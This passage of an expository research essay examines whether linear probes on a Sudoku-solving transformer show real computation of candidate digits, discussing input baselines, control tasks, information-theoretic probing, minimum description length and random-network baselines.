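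The scores themselves must therefore have moved, most clearly in the layer 8 probes. Near the end of the solution, nearly every digit is in nearly every unit, so a rule that always answered "present" would be almost perfect. The layer 8 probes' mean squared error approaches 1.0 on these boards, which means that they are predicting "absent" with high confidence almost everywhere.

One likely cause is the narrow range of the training data. Every training activation came from the same marker token, on a board with about the same number of clues. The token and the fullness of the board therefore add about the same amount to a probe's score on every training board, and fitting absorbs that amount into the bias b. Later positions have other tokens and fuller boards, so b no longer corrects by the right amount. Training probes on positions from the whole solution would test this. If this explanation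 is right, using a separate bias for each stage should restore exact match without changing the directions.

Ben-Ami and colleagues tried that kind of repair on their video probe. They fitted it on data where 69% of cases were positive and moved it to a benchmark where 13% were. It still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75, but it classified more than 99% of them as positive and was right only 14% of the time. Changing the cut-off while keeping the same direction raised accuracy to 87%. Labelling every case negative would also have scored 87%, so the ranking is the more useful result.

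A probe with a high AUC can also make many errors when one class is rare, as absent digits are late in a Sudoku. Suppose 2% of the combinations are absent and a probe has an AUC of 0.98. On average, the probe then ranks 2% of the present digits as more likely to be absent than a digit that really is absent. Since there are 49 present digits for each absent one, that is about one false alarm for every absent digit found. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a study of fake-news classifiers. When the share of positive cases fell from 46% to 12%, average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the rare class, dropped from 0.9995 to 0.9475. ROC-AUC stayed high even though the original cut-off had become unusable. The Sudoku probes from layers 4 to 7 have an AUC of about 1.0, which leaves little room for such errors, but average precision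 for the absent digits would show how much room remains.

### What the 80% might mean

The cell-content probes were the only set that never came close to perfect. Earlier work on Othello ran into a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that linear probes could not recover which squares of Othello-GPT's board held black and white discs, and concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%.

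The black/white and mine/yours labelings describe the same board. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so converting between them requires combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do that, because the turn reverses which color each owner has. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached almost 99% accuracy, so the information was in the activations.

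Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the weak probes to the network recording which digits each row, column and box contains, rather than what each cell contains. This information determines the candidates for an empty cell, but not the digit in a filled one. For example, if the clues include an 8 in row 2, in column 6 and in the box where they cross, there may be a single 8 in the crossing cell, or two or three 8s in other cells.

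A rough calculation suggests that a linear probe using unit facts alone would be right about 80% of the time. A cell-content probe has nine possible answers and none for "empty", so it is presumably scored only on boards with a clue in that cell. The right digit is then present in all three of the cell's units. The probe can add up r + c + b for each digit and pick the highest total, which can go wrong only if another digit is also present in all three units. Suppose the clues fall at random, so that each other cell is filled with a probability of about 0.29. Of the eight other digits, four sit in the part of the box that lies in the cell's row or column. Each of these needs two filled cells to appear in all three units, which has a probability of 0.29², or about 8%. The other four each need three filled cells, which has a probability of 0.29³, or about 2%. In nearly two thirds of cases,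 no other digit ties with the right one. In the rest, the probe can only pick at random among the tied digits, usually two.

The real cell-content probes stop improving at about that level, which is roughly how well they would score if the activation held the unit facts and nothing more about individual cells. The match may be partly luck, since puzzle generators don't place clues at random and a probe could break some ties with information from other units.

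Too little training data could also have lowered these probes' scores. About 30% of cells were filled, so each probe had only some 1,500 useful boards from which to learn weights for nine digits in 576 dimensions. Kniazev and Fijalkow had 150,000 test puzzles, so it would be easy to train on more and see whether the score stays at 80%. A nonlinear probe would show whether the contents are there in another form, as the disc colors were in Othello-GPT. The contents may also be stored elsewhere. Each clue has its own position in the sequence, and later layers can use attention to fetch its digit from there, so the vector at the end-of-clues marker doesn't have to contain a copy.

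## Could the probe work out the candidates by itself?

Perfect candidate probes would be less impressive if the same probes did just as well without a network, and for peer-based candidate sets they probably would. Kniazev and Fijalkow point out that candidates are a linear function of the unit facts. They don't add that, by the rules of Sudoku, candidates and unit facts are both linear functions of the clues.

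### The rule as a weighted sum

Write a puzzle's clues as a list of 729 zeros and ones, one for each combination of cell and digit. The entry x[p,d] is 1 if the puzzle gives digit d in cell p, and 0 otherwise, so a puzzle with 24 clues has 24 ones and 705 zeros. A digit d is a candidate in an empty cell exactly when none of the cell's 20 peers holds it. The score

1/2 − Σ x[p,d], summed over the 20 peers p,

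is therefore 1/2 for a candidate and −1/2 or lower for any other digit. It never falls below −5/2 on a legal board, because the peers can hold at most three copies of a digit, one in each unit.

This score is a linear probe with a weight of −1 on 20 entries, a weight of 0 on the other 709 and a bias of 1/2. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 20 raises the probe's probabilities above 99.99% for candidates and lowers them below 0.01% for everything else.

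In the first example, only 8 was possible in the empty cell at row 2, column 6. No peer holds an 8, so the score for 8 is 1/2 − 0 = 0.5 and the probe accepts it. The row holds a 6, but the column and the box do not, so the score for 6 is 1/2 − 1 = −0.5 and the probe rejects it.

Unit facts are even simpler. A digit is present in a row if its nine entries for that row add up to 1, so the probe gives each entry a weight of 1 and uses a bias of −1/2.

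### A probe with no network

The obvious check is to train the same 729 candidate probes on the clue list instead of on activations, as an input baseline. Suitable weights exist, but logistic regression still has to find them from the data, which looks well suited to the task. A given cell is empty in about 3,600 of the 5,120 training puzzles. Each of the 20 entries that matter is 1 in about 120 of those, and in all of these cases the digit is not a candidate. The two answers are also well balanced, since a digit would be a candidate in an empty cell a little under half the time if clues fell at random.

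The baseline should therefore score close to perfect, though only a trial run can show how close. If it matches the probes on the network's middle layers, their perfect score shows that the network kept enough information about the clues in a convenient form, but not whether the network worked out any candidates. If the baseline falls well short when trained on the same number of puzzles, the network has at least made the candidates easier for a probe to learn.

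Kniazev and Fijalkow report no input baseline in the main text or the appendices. One would be easy to run, since they released their dataset and a model checkpoint.

### From the clues to the end-of-clues marker

A single attention head could produce activations nearly equivalent to a clue list. Suppose a head at the end-of-clues marker gives equal weight to the marker and the n clues before it, each clue token contributes a fixed vector, and the marker contributes nothing. The head's output is then the sum of the clue vectors divided by n + 1. If the clue vectors are linearly independent, so that no clue's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a probe can separate them and apply the same 20 weights as before.

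Dividing by n + 1 shrinks the scores but keeps candidates separable from other digits. According to OpenML, boards in the dataset have at most 31 clues. Leaving out the bias, a candidate therefore scores 0 and any other digit scores −1/32 or lower, so a cut-off at −1/64 separates them on every board. The candidate probes would be perfect even though this head would only have averaged its input.

A vector of 576 numbers is too small for the full version of this argument. At least 153 of the 729 clue vectors would be linear combinations of the others, so no linear probe could recover every clue exactly from every conceivable input. The 243 unit facts do fit, and only 189 of them are independent. For example, the number of 8s in the top three rows always equals the number of 8s in the top three boxes.

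The limit on width is less strict than it seems, because only about 24 of the 729 entries are 1 at any time. Features that are rarely active together can share dimensions, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected to compressed sensing, a field of mathematics. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed for k active features out of n grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 24 clues out of 729, this gives about 82 multiplied by a constant.

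However, compressed sensing allows nonlinear recovery, and a linear probe needs more width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if a linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features, the width must grow roughly with k². The square of 24 is 576, but the result leaves constants open, so the match is not evidence either way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that average accuracy can differ from what such worst-case results suggest. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any one set of active features, a width proportional to k log n is enough with high probability.

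In a rough calculation, each clue gets a random direction in 576 dimensions, so two directions typically overlap by about 1/√576, or 1/24. A probe can check for a clue by taking the dot product of its direction with the sum of all the clue vectors on the board. The result is 1 if the clue is there and 0 if it isn't, plus interference of about √24/24, or 0.2, from about 24 other clues. A cut-off at 0.5 gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time, and a trained probe can do better by canceling part of the interference.

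Properties that sum over many entries pick up more interference. A unit fact depends on nine entries and a candidate on 20, so by the same kind of estimate, even the best linear probe would get about 4% of the unit facts and 10% of the candidates wrong. If a network had only compressed its clues into 576 dimensions at random, probes should therefore predict cell contents well and candidates less well.

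### Does the network do more than carry its clues?

The trained network gives the opposite result. Its candidate and unit probes are perfect, but its cell-content probes reach only about 80%. Cell contents should be the easiest of the three to recover from a copy of the clues, because each answer depends on a single entry. So if the probes had enough training data, the activation at the marker is not a general-purpose copy of the clues, and the candidate probes cannot be working from one.

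The angles between the candidate probes suggest the same. If every clue had its own direction, at right angles to the others, the cosine between two candidate probes for the same digit would be the number of peers their cells share, divided by 20. Two cells that share only a row have seven peers in common, for a cosine of 0.35, and two that share a row and a box have 13, for 0.65. A sum of unit directions predicts almost the same values, 0.33 and 0.67. The two accounts differ for cells in the same band that share no unit. Such cells have six peers in common, so clue-by-clue storage predicts 0.30, whereas the sum of units predicts 0. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured 0.06 at layer 6.

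But the network could have built the unit facts with very little computation. Suppose training gave each clue token a vector that is the sum of three directions, one each for its digit in its row, column and box. Averaging these vectors would then preserve the count of each digit in each unit but lose most of the detail about cells. That would produce both the perfect results from the unit probes and the weak results from the cell-content probes. This is a realistic possibility because the network's output vectors have a similar arrangement by unit.

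If a single averaging step produced the unit facts, they would be available after the first layer, but the unit probes succeed only from layer 4. This counts against that simple explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the network computes anything complicated in between. The marker has to collect its clues from other positions, so the probes may succeed late because the clues arrive late. Cell-content probes also peak at layer 4, even though cell contents need no computation.

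Timing is more informative when each cell has its own position. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) probed a network that holds a separate state for each Sudoku cell and refines it over 16 rounds. The probes could detect whether a cell held a clue from the earliest states. Properties that depend on the solution, such as whether the network's current answer for a cell was right, became easier to read over the rounds, and the probes reached about 90% accuracy at the end. Each clue was at its own cell's position from the start, so information moving between cells can't explain the later gains in the same way.

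### Too few examples?

The cell-content probes might instead be weak because they had too little training data. A shortage would affect them more than the other two sets of probes because they have fewer positive examples. A particular digit is the clue in a particular cell in only about 3.4% of puzzles, or about 170 of the 5,120. A unit fact is true in about 1,500 puzzles, and a candidate probe has a similar number of positive examples. If data is the problem, the activation could contain all the clues even though the cell-content probes can't find them.

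For a strong signal, 170 examples would be plenty. In the random code described above, a crude method would be to average the activations for each digit in a cell, then assign each new board to the digit whose average fits best. By a rough estimate, even this would be right about 99% of the time. A shortage of examples can therefore explain the 80% only if the details of individual cells are weak compared with everything else in the activation.

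A learning curve would test whether the activations hold the clues or little more than the unit facts. Researchers could fit the cell-content probes on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 of the held-back puzzles and test them on others. They should also train the same probes on the 729 clue entries and, separately, on the 243 true unit facts, neither of which requires the network. If the probes trained on activations level off at the same accuracy as those trained on the unit facts, the activations probably hold the unit facts and little else about the cells. If their accuracy keeps rising towards that of the probes trained on the clue entries, the activations also hold the clues, and the candidate probes may be working out the candidates from them.

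### A target that no weighted sum can reach

Peer-based candidates suit a linear probe because one peer containing a digit is enough to exclude that digit from the cell. Solver-reduced candidates can depend on combinations of clues, some of which no weighted sum can capture.

Suppose an empty target cell has no 2 among its peers, and no strategy other than the naked pairs described here affects its 2. Cells A and B are in its row, and cells C and D are in its column. Each of these four cells can still take 2, 6 or 9. Each also has its own possible extra clue, a 9 that is a peer of that cell but of none of the other three, which would narrow the cell to {2, 6}. Narrowing both A and B makes them a naked pair, which removes the 2 from the target. The same is true of C and D. Narrowing just one cell in the row and one in the column doesn't create a pair.

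| Cells narrowed to {2, 6} | Naked pair | Does the target keep its 2? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | in the row | no |
| C and D | in the column | no |
| A and C | none | yes |
| B and D | none | yes |

Let s be the score that some linear probe gives to "2 is a candidate in the target". Each extra clue changes s by a fixed amount, whatever the other clues are. The first two boards together contain each extra clue once, and so do the last two, so

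s(A,B) + s(C,D) = s(A,C) + s(B,D).

A correct probe would need both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. If the four extra 9s lie in different rows, columns and boxes, the same proof applies to a probe on the 243 unit facts. So a linear probe could not work out every elimination by itself, even from perfect unit facts.

The proof needs both pairs. With A and B alone, a weighted sum could give each of their extra clues half a point and exclude the 2 only when the total reached one. A weighted sum fails here because either pair of clues is enough to exclude the 2, but one clue from each pair is not. A nonlinear probe could represent this rule, which is a good reason to keep the probe linear in this test.

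The 2 remains a peer-based candidate on all four boards. The extra clues are all 9s, so none of them puts a 2 among the target's peers.

### Naked singles

A simpler property, whether a cell has exactly one peer-based candidate left (a naked single), has the same structure. Suppose an empty cell's peers already hold the digits 3 to 8. Two more of its peers, one in its row and one in its column but both outside its box, each hold a 1 or a 2. Of the four possible boards, the two where these digits differ leave only 9 for the cell, and the two where they match leave two candidates. Taken together, the two boards with a naked single again contain the same clues as the two without, so no weighted sum of clues or unit facts can classify all four correctly.

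The trained network seems to separate such cases. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the average activity of neurons in the last feed-forward block for different numbers of candidates in a cell. They found 91 neurons that each activate only when a particular cell has a single candidate, and every cell has at least one such neuron. These neurons activate when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, much as a linear probe does. Something close to "only one candidate left" must therefore be linearly readable from the residual stream just before that block, and averaging the clues could not generally make it so.

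This is better evidence of computation than the perfect candidate probes. It still needs an input baseline, because a weighted sum can do well on ordinary boards without being right on all four special ones. For example, a cell with many filled peers is more likely to be a naked single, and a linear probe can count filled peers. A sharper test would check whether the neurons respond correctly when a cell has many filled peers but some of those peers share digits.

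### Scoring only where the definitions differ

The peer-based rule alone could also score well overall on solver-reduced sets, so the informative cases are the digits that the solver has eliminated even though no peer holds them.

The correct answer for all of those digits is "not a candidate", so a probe that rejected everything would get every one right. The test therefore needs to compare each eliminated digit with a digit that the solver kept in the same cell. It would measure how often the probe gives the kept digit the higher score, counting ties as half. The peer-based rule scores both digits at exactly 1/2, so it always ties and gets 50%.

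The solver should produce the labels by repeating all its elimination strategies until none removes another digit, so that its candidate lists contain no digits that a naked pair would exclude.

Shah and colleagues' network is the better one to probe, because it learned from a solver that used such eliminations. The probe should use an activation from before any token that names the target cell.

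This test also needs an input baseline, trained on the same labels and scored on the same pairs of digits. The baseline may beat 50%, because some arrangements of clues make a naked pair more likely and a weighted sum can capture that. If a linear probe on the activations clearly beats the baseline, the activations contain combinations of clues that the probe could not have formed itself. A network with random weights also forms some of these combinations, so a probe on the trained network would have to beat a probe on a random one too.

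## How do control tasks separate reading from learning?

Unlike an input baseline, which changes the probe's input, a control task keeps the activations and replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that training would not have led the network to encode. If the probe can learn these labels too, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the network encodes them. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in 2019 for experiments on grammar. Researchers have disputed it since, and it needs some redesign for Sudoku.

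### Arbitrary labels for words

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language network from 2018 that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 tags such as singular noun, plural noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence.

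Each word's control tag is drawn independently, so grammar and context don't help a probe predict it. But the word keeps the same tag wherever it appears, so a probe can still get the tag right in new sentences if it can tell which word a vector stands for and has memorized that word's tag. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a fresh tag for every occurrence, even a probe with unlimited memory would have scored at chance on new sentences, and the test would not have measured the probe's capacity to learn.

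Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with at least one hidden layer between input and output.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
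| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large MLP also learned almost all of the arbitrary tags. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and 12 points on the control, so most of the extra capacity had gone into memorizing words. Dropout, which was then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity. The linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary tags right, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorization.

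Selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. The large MLP could have memorized the parts of speech, but its selectivity doesn't show whether it did. Selectivity also depends on how hard the control is. In a second experiment, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control used only three rules, which linked a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Real grammar is more complicated than three rules, so the negative selectivity may be due as much to an easy control as to a bad probe.

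### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no real difference between a probe that reads a property and one that learns it. They measure what an activation R reveals about a label T by their mutual information,

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The network computes R from the sentence S and nothing else, so R can't contain more information about T than S does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, it doesn't contain less either.

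The researcher can't observe H(T|R) directly, but a probe's average loss can never fall below it, apart from sampling error. This gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − average loss of the probe

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the strongest probe available and see no reason to limit it. They also question why a probe should be penalized for memorizing words, since memorization is part of knowing a language.

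Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that takes account of context, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, fastText reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because its activations still identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to probes that could not learn to extract all the information from limited training data. They concede that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to find a rigorous measure of that.

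*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that changing the labels and changing the representation are equivalent controls if the change is random, so the two sides are closer in practice than they appear.

The objection is especially strong for Sudoku, because the clues determine even the finished grid. The end-of-clues marker starts with no information about the puzzle's clues. After the first layer's attention has mixed the clue vectors into it, two different puzzles will almost certainly have at least slightly different activations, so the marker already contains the solution as measured by mutual information. Yet Kniazev and Fijalkow's linear probes recover the unit facts reliably only from layer 4, and mutual information does not reflect that change.

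### Counting the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

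L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly, which makes the total longer.

Suppose two hypothetical candidate probes both reach 99% accuracy, the first after 100 of 5,120 puzzles and the second only after 4,000. If encoding a yes-or-no label takes one bit before a probe has learned anything and 0.08 bits afterwards, encoding the labels takes about 500 bits with the first probe and about 4,100 with the second.

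In a second version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. Weights that have to be exact take more bits to send, so a complicated probe needs more bits than a simple one. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Selectivity would suggest that the layer encodes nothing about grammar. But with the variational code, the arbitrary tags took 267,000 bits and the real ones only 163,000. Training also removed units the probe didn't need, which left 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for real tags and 214 and 137 for arbitrary ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but description length was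 always shorter for the real task.

This measure could help with Sudoku because it distinguishes between probes that all score perfectly. The candidate probes are perfect in layers 4 to 6, and probes trained on the raw clues may be too. If the labels take fewer bits to encode given the activations than given the clues, the network has made the candidates easier to learn. A short code given the activations would not show this on its own, because the rule for peer-based candidates is also simple when applied to the raw clues.

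### Measuring what the activations add

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) answers Pimentel and colleagues with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the readable one. The paper therefore limits the measure to what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. It defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss any probe in the family can achieve. Computation can lower this number, just as decryption makes a document readable.

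Their method, conditional probing, trains one probe on a baseline B together with the activations, and another on B together with zeros:

gain = score(B, activations) − score(B, zeros)

When a probe sees both the baseline and the activations, the activations only have to supply what the baseline lacks. In the usual comparison, one probe sees only the activations and the other only the baseline, so the activations score lower if the network has discarded information that the baseline contains.

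Conditional probing helped settle a question about ELMo's two upper layers. The first gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second, but Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes on the first layer could more easily identify the word itself. In the usual comparison, the first layer improved on context-free word vectors by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. With conditional probing, the improvements were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the original difference between the layers therefore came from information already in the word vectors.

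For peer-based candidates, conditional probing on top of the clues would show very little. A linear probe on the clues alone should be nearly perfect, so the gain would be close to zero whether or not the network had worked out any candidates. Solver-reduced sets leave more to find. Let e be 1 if the solver has eliminated digit d from a cell by some strategy such as a naked pair, and 0 otherwise. The digit remains a candidate exactly when

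1/2 − Σ x[p,d] − e > 0

with the sum taken over the cell's 20 peers, as in the peer-based rule. Suppose a network's activations encode e but not the peers. A probe on those activations alone would do badly, perhaps worse than a probe on the clues, even though the network had done the harder part of the work. Given both, a linear probe could apply the whole rule, and the gain would show that the activations contain e.

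### Why a high control score can mislead

Control tasks are based on the assumption that arbitrary labels test only the probe, since no network could have encoded them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that performance on these labels also depends on the network. They probed GPT-2 with two ordinary probes and with prompting, in which they trained a series of vectors, placed them before the sentence, and had GPT-2 itself predict the tag. They then repeated the control task on a GPT-2 with random weights.

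| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Arbitrary tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Arbitrary tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

All three methods did much worse on the same arbitrary tags when the network's weights were random. Prompting learned almost nothing, given that always guessing the most common tag would score 6.58%. Yet on the trained network it had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8, which should mean it was the most able to learn a task by itself.

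A probe can only memorize a label for a word if it can recognize the word from the activations, and training the model may make that easier. A high control score may therefore come from activations that identify the word clearly, as well as from a powerful probe. This is a problem when using selectivity to choose between probes, but it is useful for Sudoku, where we want to know whether the activations still contain the individual clues. A control task can test that if we keep the probe the same and make the control labels depend on the clues.

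### Two recent controls

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used random labels to check probes on DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper tested whether a probe can decode the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question before the text reveals it. An attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far using learned weights, predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy on new questions. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, which is about chance, and a linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85%.

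Boppana and colleagues conclude that the attention probe reads the answer from the model rather than working it out. The random labels are weak support for this, because the paper doesn't specify whether they followed a consistent rule, as Hewitt and Liang's did. Without such a rule, a probe could memorize every training question and still score at chance on new ones. The conclusion is still plausible, because the questions cover 57 subjects and a probe trained on fewer than 5,000 questions could hardly have learned enough facts to answer the rest. Working out the answer is much easier for a Sudoku probe, which can derive a candidate from the clues with just 20 equal weights.

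Mehrafarin and Konstas use probes to predict which activations lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in a model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might simply detect how far along the text is. They designed their controls around this shortcut. In the first, they gave all activations at the same position one fixed random label. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any link between the labels and the individual activations.

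| Labels | AUC, LLaMA 3.1 8B | AUC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity is 0.221 and 0.197 against the first control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the second. The shuffled labels are the more informative control because they measure how much the probe can gain from position alone, which is very little. The real probe outperformed this control in all 50 combinations of task and model.

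The same method would suit naked singles in Sudoku, where a probe can do fairly well by counting filled peers. To measure how well counting alone does, a researcher could shuffle the "naked single" labels among boards where the cell has the same number of filled peers. If a probe trained on the real labels does much better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it must be using more than the count.

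### A control with scrambled units

Hewitt and Liang's random tags don't transfer directly to Sudoku. A probe can memorize a word's tag because words recur across sentences, but it can't have memorized an arbitrary label for a new test puzzle. A Sudoku control needs an arbitrary rule that applies to new puzzles and is as hard to learn from the clues as the real rule.

One proposal, apparently untried, is to scramble the units. The experimenter would randomly rearrange the 81 cells into a second, imaginary grid and use the same arrangement for every puzzle. The imaginary grid's rows, columns and boxes would be 27 groups of nine cells scattered over the real board. Each cell would still belong to three groups and have 20 peers. The control probes for units would predict whether a digit is present in a scrambled group, and those for candidates would predict whether it is absent from all of a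 cell's scrambled peers. The network, activations, puzzles and type of probe would stay the same.

For a probe on the raw clues, the two tasks are about equally hard, since each candidate still depends on 20 entries with equal weights. The labels are also similarly balanced. With 24 clues, a given digit is present in about 30% of real units and about 27% of scrambled groups, where two copies of a digit can fall into the same group. Each control unit probe would have about 1,400 positive examples among 5,120 puzzles, compared with 1,500 for a real one. A lack of data would therefore be unlikely to explain a large gap between the scores, though it may still explain the weak cell-content probes.

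If the probes do equally well on real and scrambled units, the activations probably contain the raw clues, and the probe can group them in any way the labels require. If the probes do much better on real units, the network has organized the clues by row, column and box. It must have learned this grouping, because its input tokens are 729 arbitrary symbols that don't indicate which cells belong together.

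The control score would stay above chance even if the activations contained only the real unit facts, because knowing which rows, columns and boxes contain an 8 narrows down where the 8s are. Recording whether a digit is in each cell takes 81 dimensions, and the unit facts cover 21 of them, so a linear probe could account for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in how often the digit occurs in a scrambled group. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85, compared with 1.0 for real units. A control AUC near 0.85 would suggest that the activations contain only unit facts, while one near 1.0 would suggest that they contain the raw clues. Some scrambled groups will overlap with real units more than others, so the experiment should use several random arrangements and report the spread.

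Even if the gap were large, the network might have formed the unit facts by a single averaging step, and the probe might have combined them into candidates.

### Keeping copies of a puzzle together

The test puzzles also have to be new, not rearranged or relabeled copies of training puzzles. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, or rotating or reflecting the grid, gives another valid puzzle. So does reordering the three rows within a band, the three bands, the three columns within a stack, or the three stacks. Together these changes allow 3,359,232 rearrangements of the cells and 362,880 relabelings of the digits.

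A transformed copy of a puzzle can be almost identical to the original in the labels a probe has to predict. Swapping only the 1s and 2s leaves the other seven digits and their peer-based candidates in place, so 567 of the 729 labels are unchanged, although the exact activations can differ. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a flexible probe can score well by recognizing the puzzle. Separate linear probes for each cell and digit are less able to exploit rotated copies, but a nonlinear probe shared across the board might do so.

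All versions of a puzzle should therefore go into the same part of the data. If the researchers made the copies themselves, they only need to record which original each copy came from. Otherwise, a program can convert each puzzle to a standard form, for example by generating every rearrangement, renumbering the digits in each by order of appearance, and keeping the version that comes first alphabetically. Puzzles with the same standard form should stay together, as should activations from different moves of one solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise split their data by question, so that no probe was tested on reasoning it had partly seen in training.

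### Decoding without labels

A probe fitted without labels can't learn the task from them. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) decodes a network called NeuroSAT in this way. NeuroSAT works on satisfiability problems, which consist of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". A solution assigns values to all the variables so that every clause is true.

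NeuroSAT is a graph network, so it keeps a vector for each clause and each literal (a statement such as "x₁ is true" or "x₁ is false") and updates it with messages from connected clauses and literals. Its only training label for each problem was one bit indicating whether a solution existed. The problems came in pairs, one solvable and one not, that differed in one literal of one clause. The network correctly classified 85% of new problems with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses.

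Selsam and colleagues then looked for the solutions themselves. They applied k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the literal vectors of each problem into two clusters with centers Δ₁ and Δ₂. A variable x, with the opposite literal x̄, went into the first group if

‖x − Δ₁‖² + ‖x̄ − Δ₂‖² < ‖x − Δ₂‖² + ‖x̄ − Δ₁‖²

and into the second group otherwise. The clustering does not indicate which group is true, so they tried both possibilities and checked them against the clauses. This produced a valid solution for 70% of the solvable problems.

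The clustering method had no access to the clauses or to any solved example, so it could not have learned to solve the problems. It could try only two assignments per problem, out of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible ones, so the network must have done nearly all the computation needed to find a solution. Anyone can check a solution by substituting the values into the clauses, so the result doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of labels.

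This method would not work directly on Kniazev and Fijalkow's network. NeuroSAT has a separate vector for each literal, but their end-of-clues marker has one vector for the whole board, so there are no separate vectors to divide into two groups. The nearest equivalent would be to apply the network's own unembedding matrix to that vector and split each cell's nine scores at the largest gap. This requires no labels and no prior knowledge of how many candidates there are. If the upper groups matched the candidate sets, it would be hard to attribute the match to the decoder having learned the rules of Sudoku. A failure would be less informative, because the network might encode the candidates in directions the matrix does not pick up.

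## Would an untrained network score as well?

An untrained baseline keeps the puzzles, labels and probe but replaces the trained network with one of the same architecture whose weights are random, whereas a control task keeps the network and changes the labels. Because the random network has learned nothing about Sudoku, any candidate sets the probe recovers from it must come from the clues, the arbitrary mixing done by random layers, or the probe itself. Random networks pass a surprising number of probing tests, partly for mathematical reasons.

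### Why random features can be enough

Each unit of a random layer computes an arbitrary function of the input. A single unit is unlikely to match the property a researcher is probing for, but a linear probe can take a weighted sum of hundreds of units, using the weights that fit best. With enough units, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) state this as a proposition in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

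Let z(x) be a list of k properties of the input x, and let the random network supply d features

f(x) = (ψ₁(x), …, ψ_d(x)) / √d

where the ψ are independent random draws and none ever exceeds K in size. Suppose that each property is a weighted average over all the features the draw could have produced, with weights whose root mean square is at most R. Choose any error ε and any failure probability δ. If

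d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a matrix W for which

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε.
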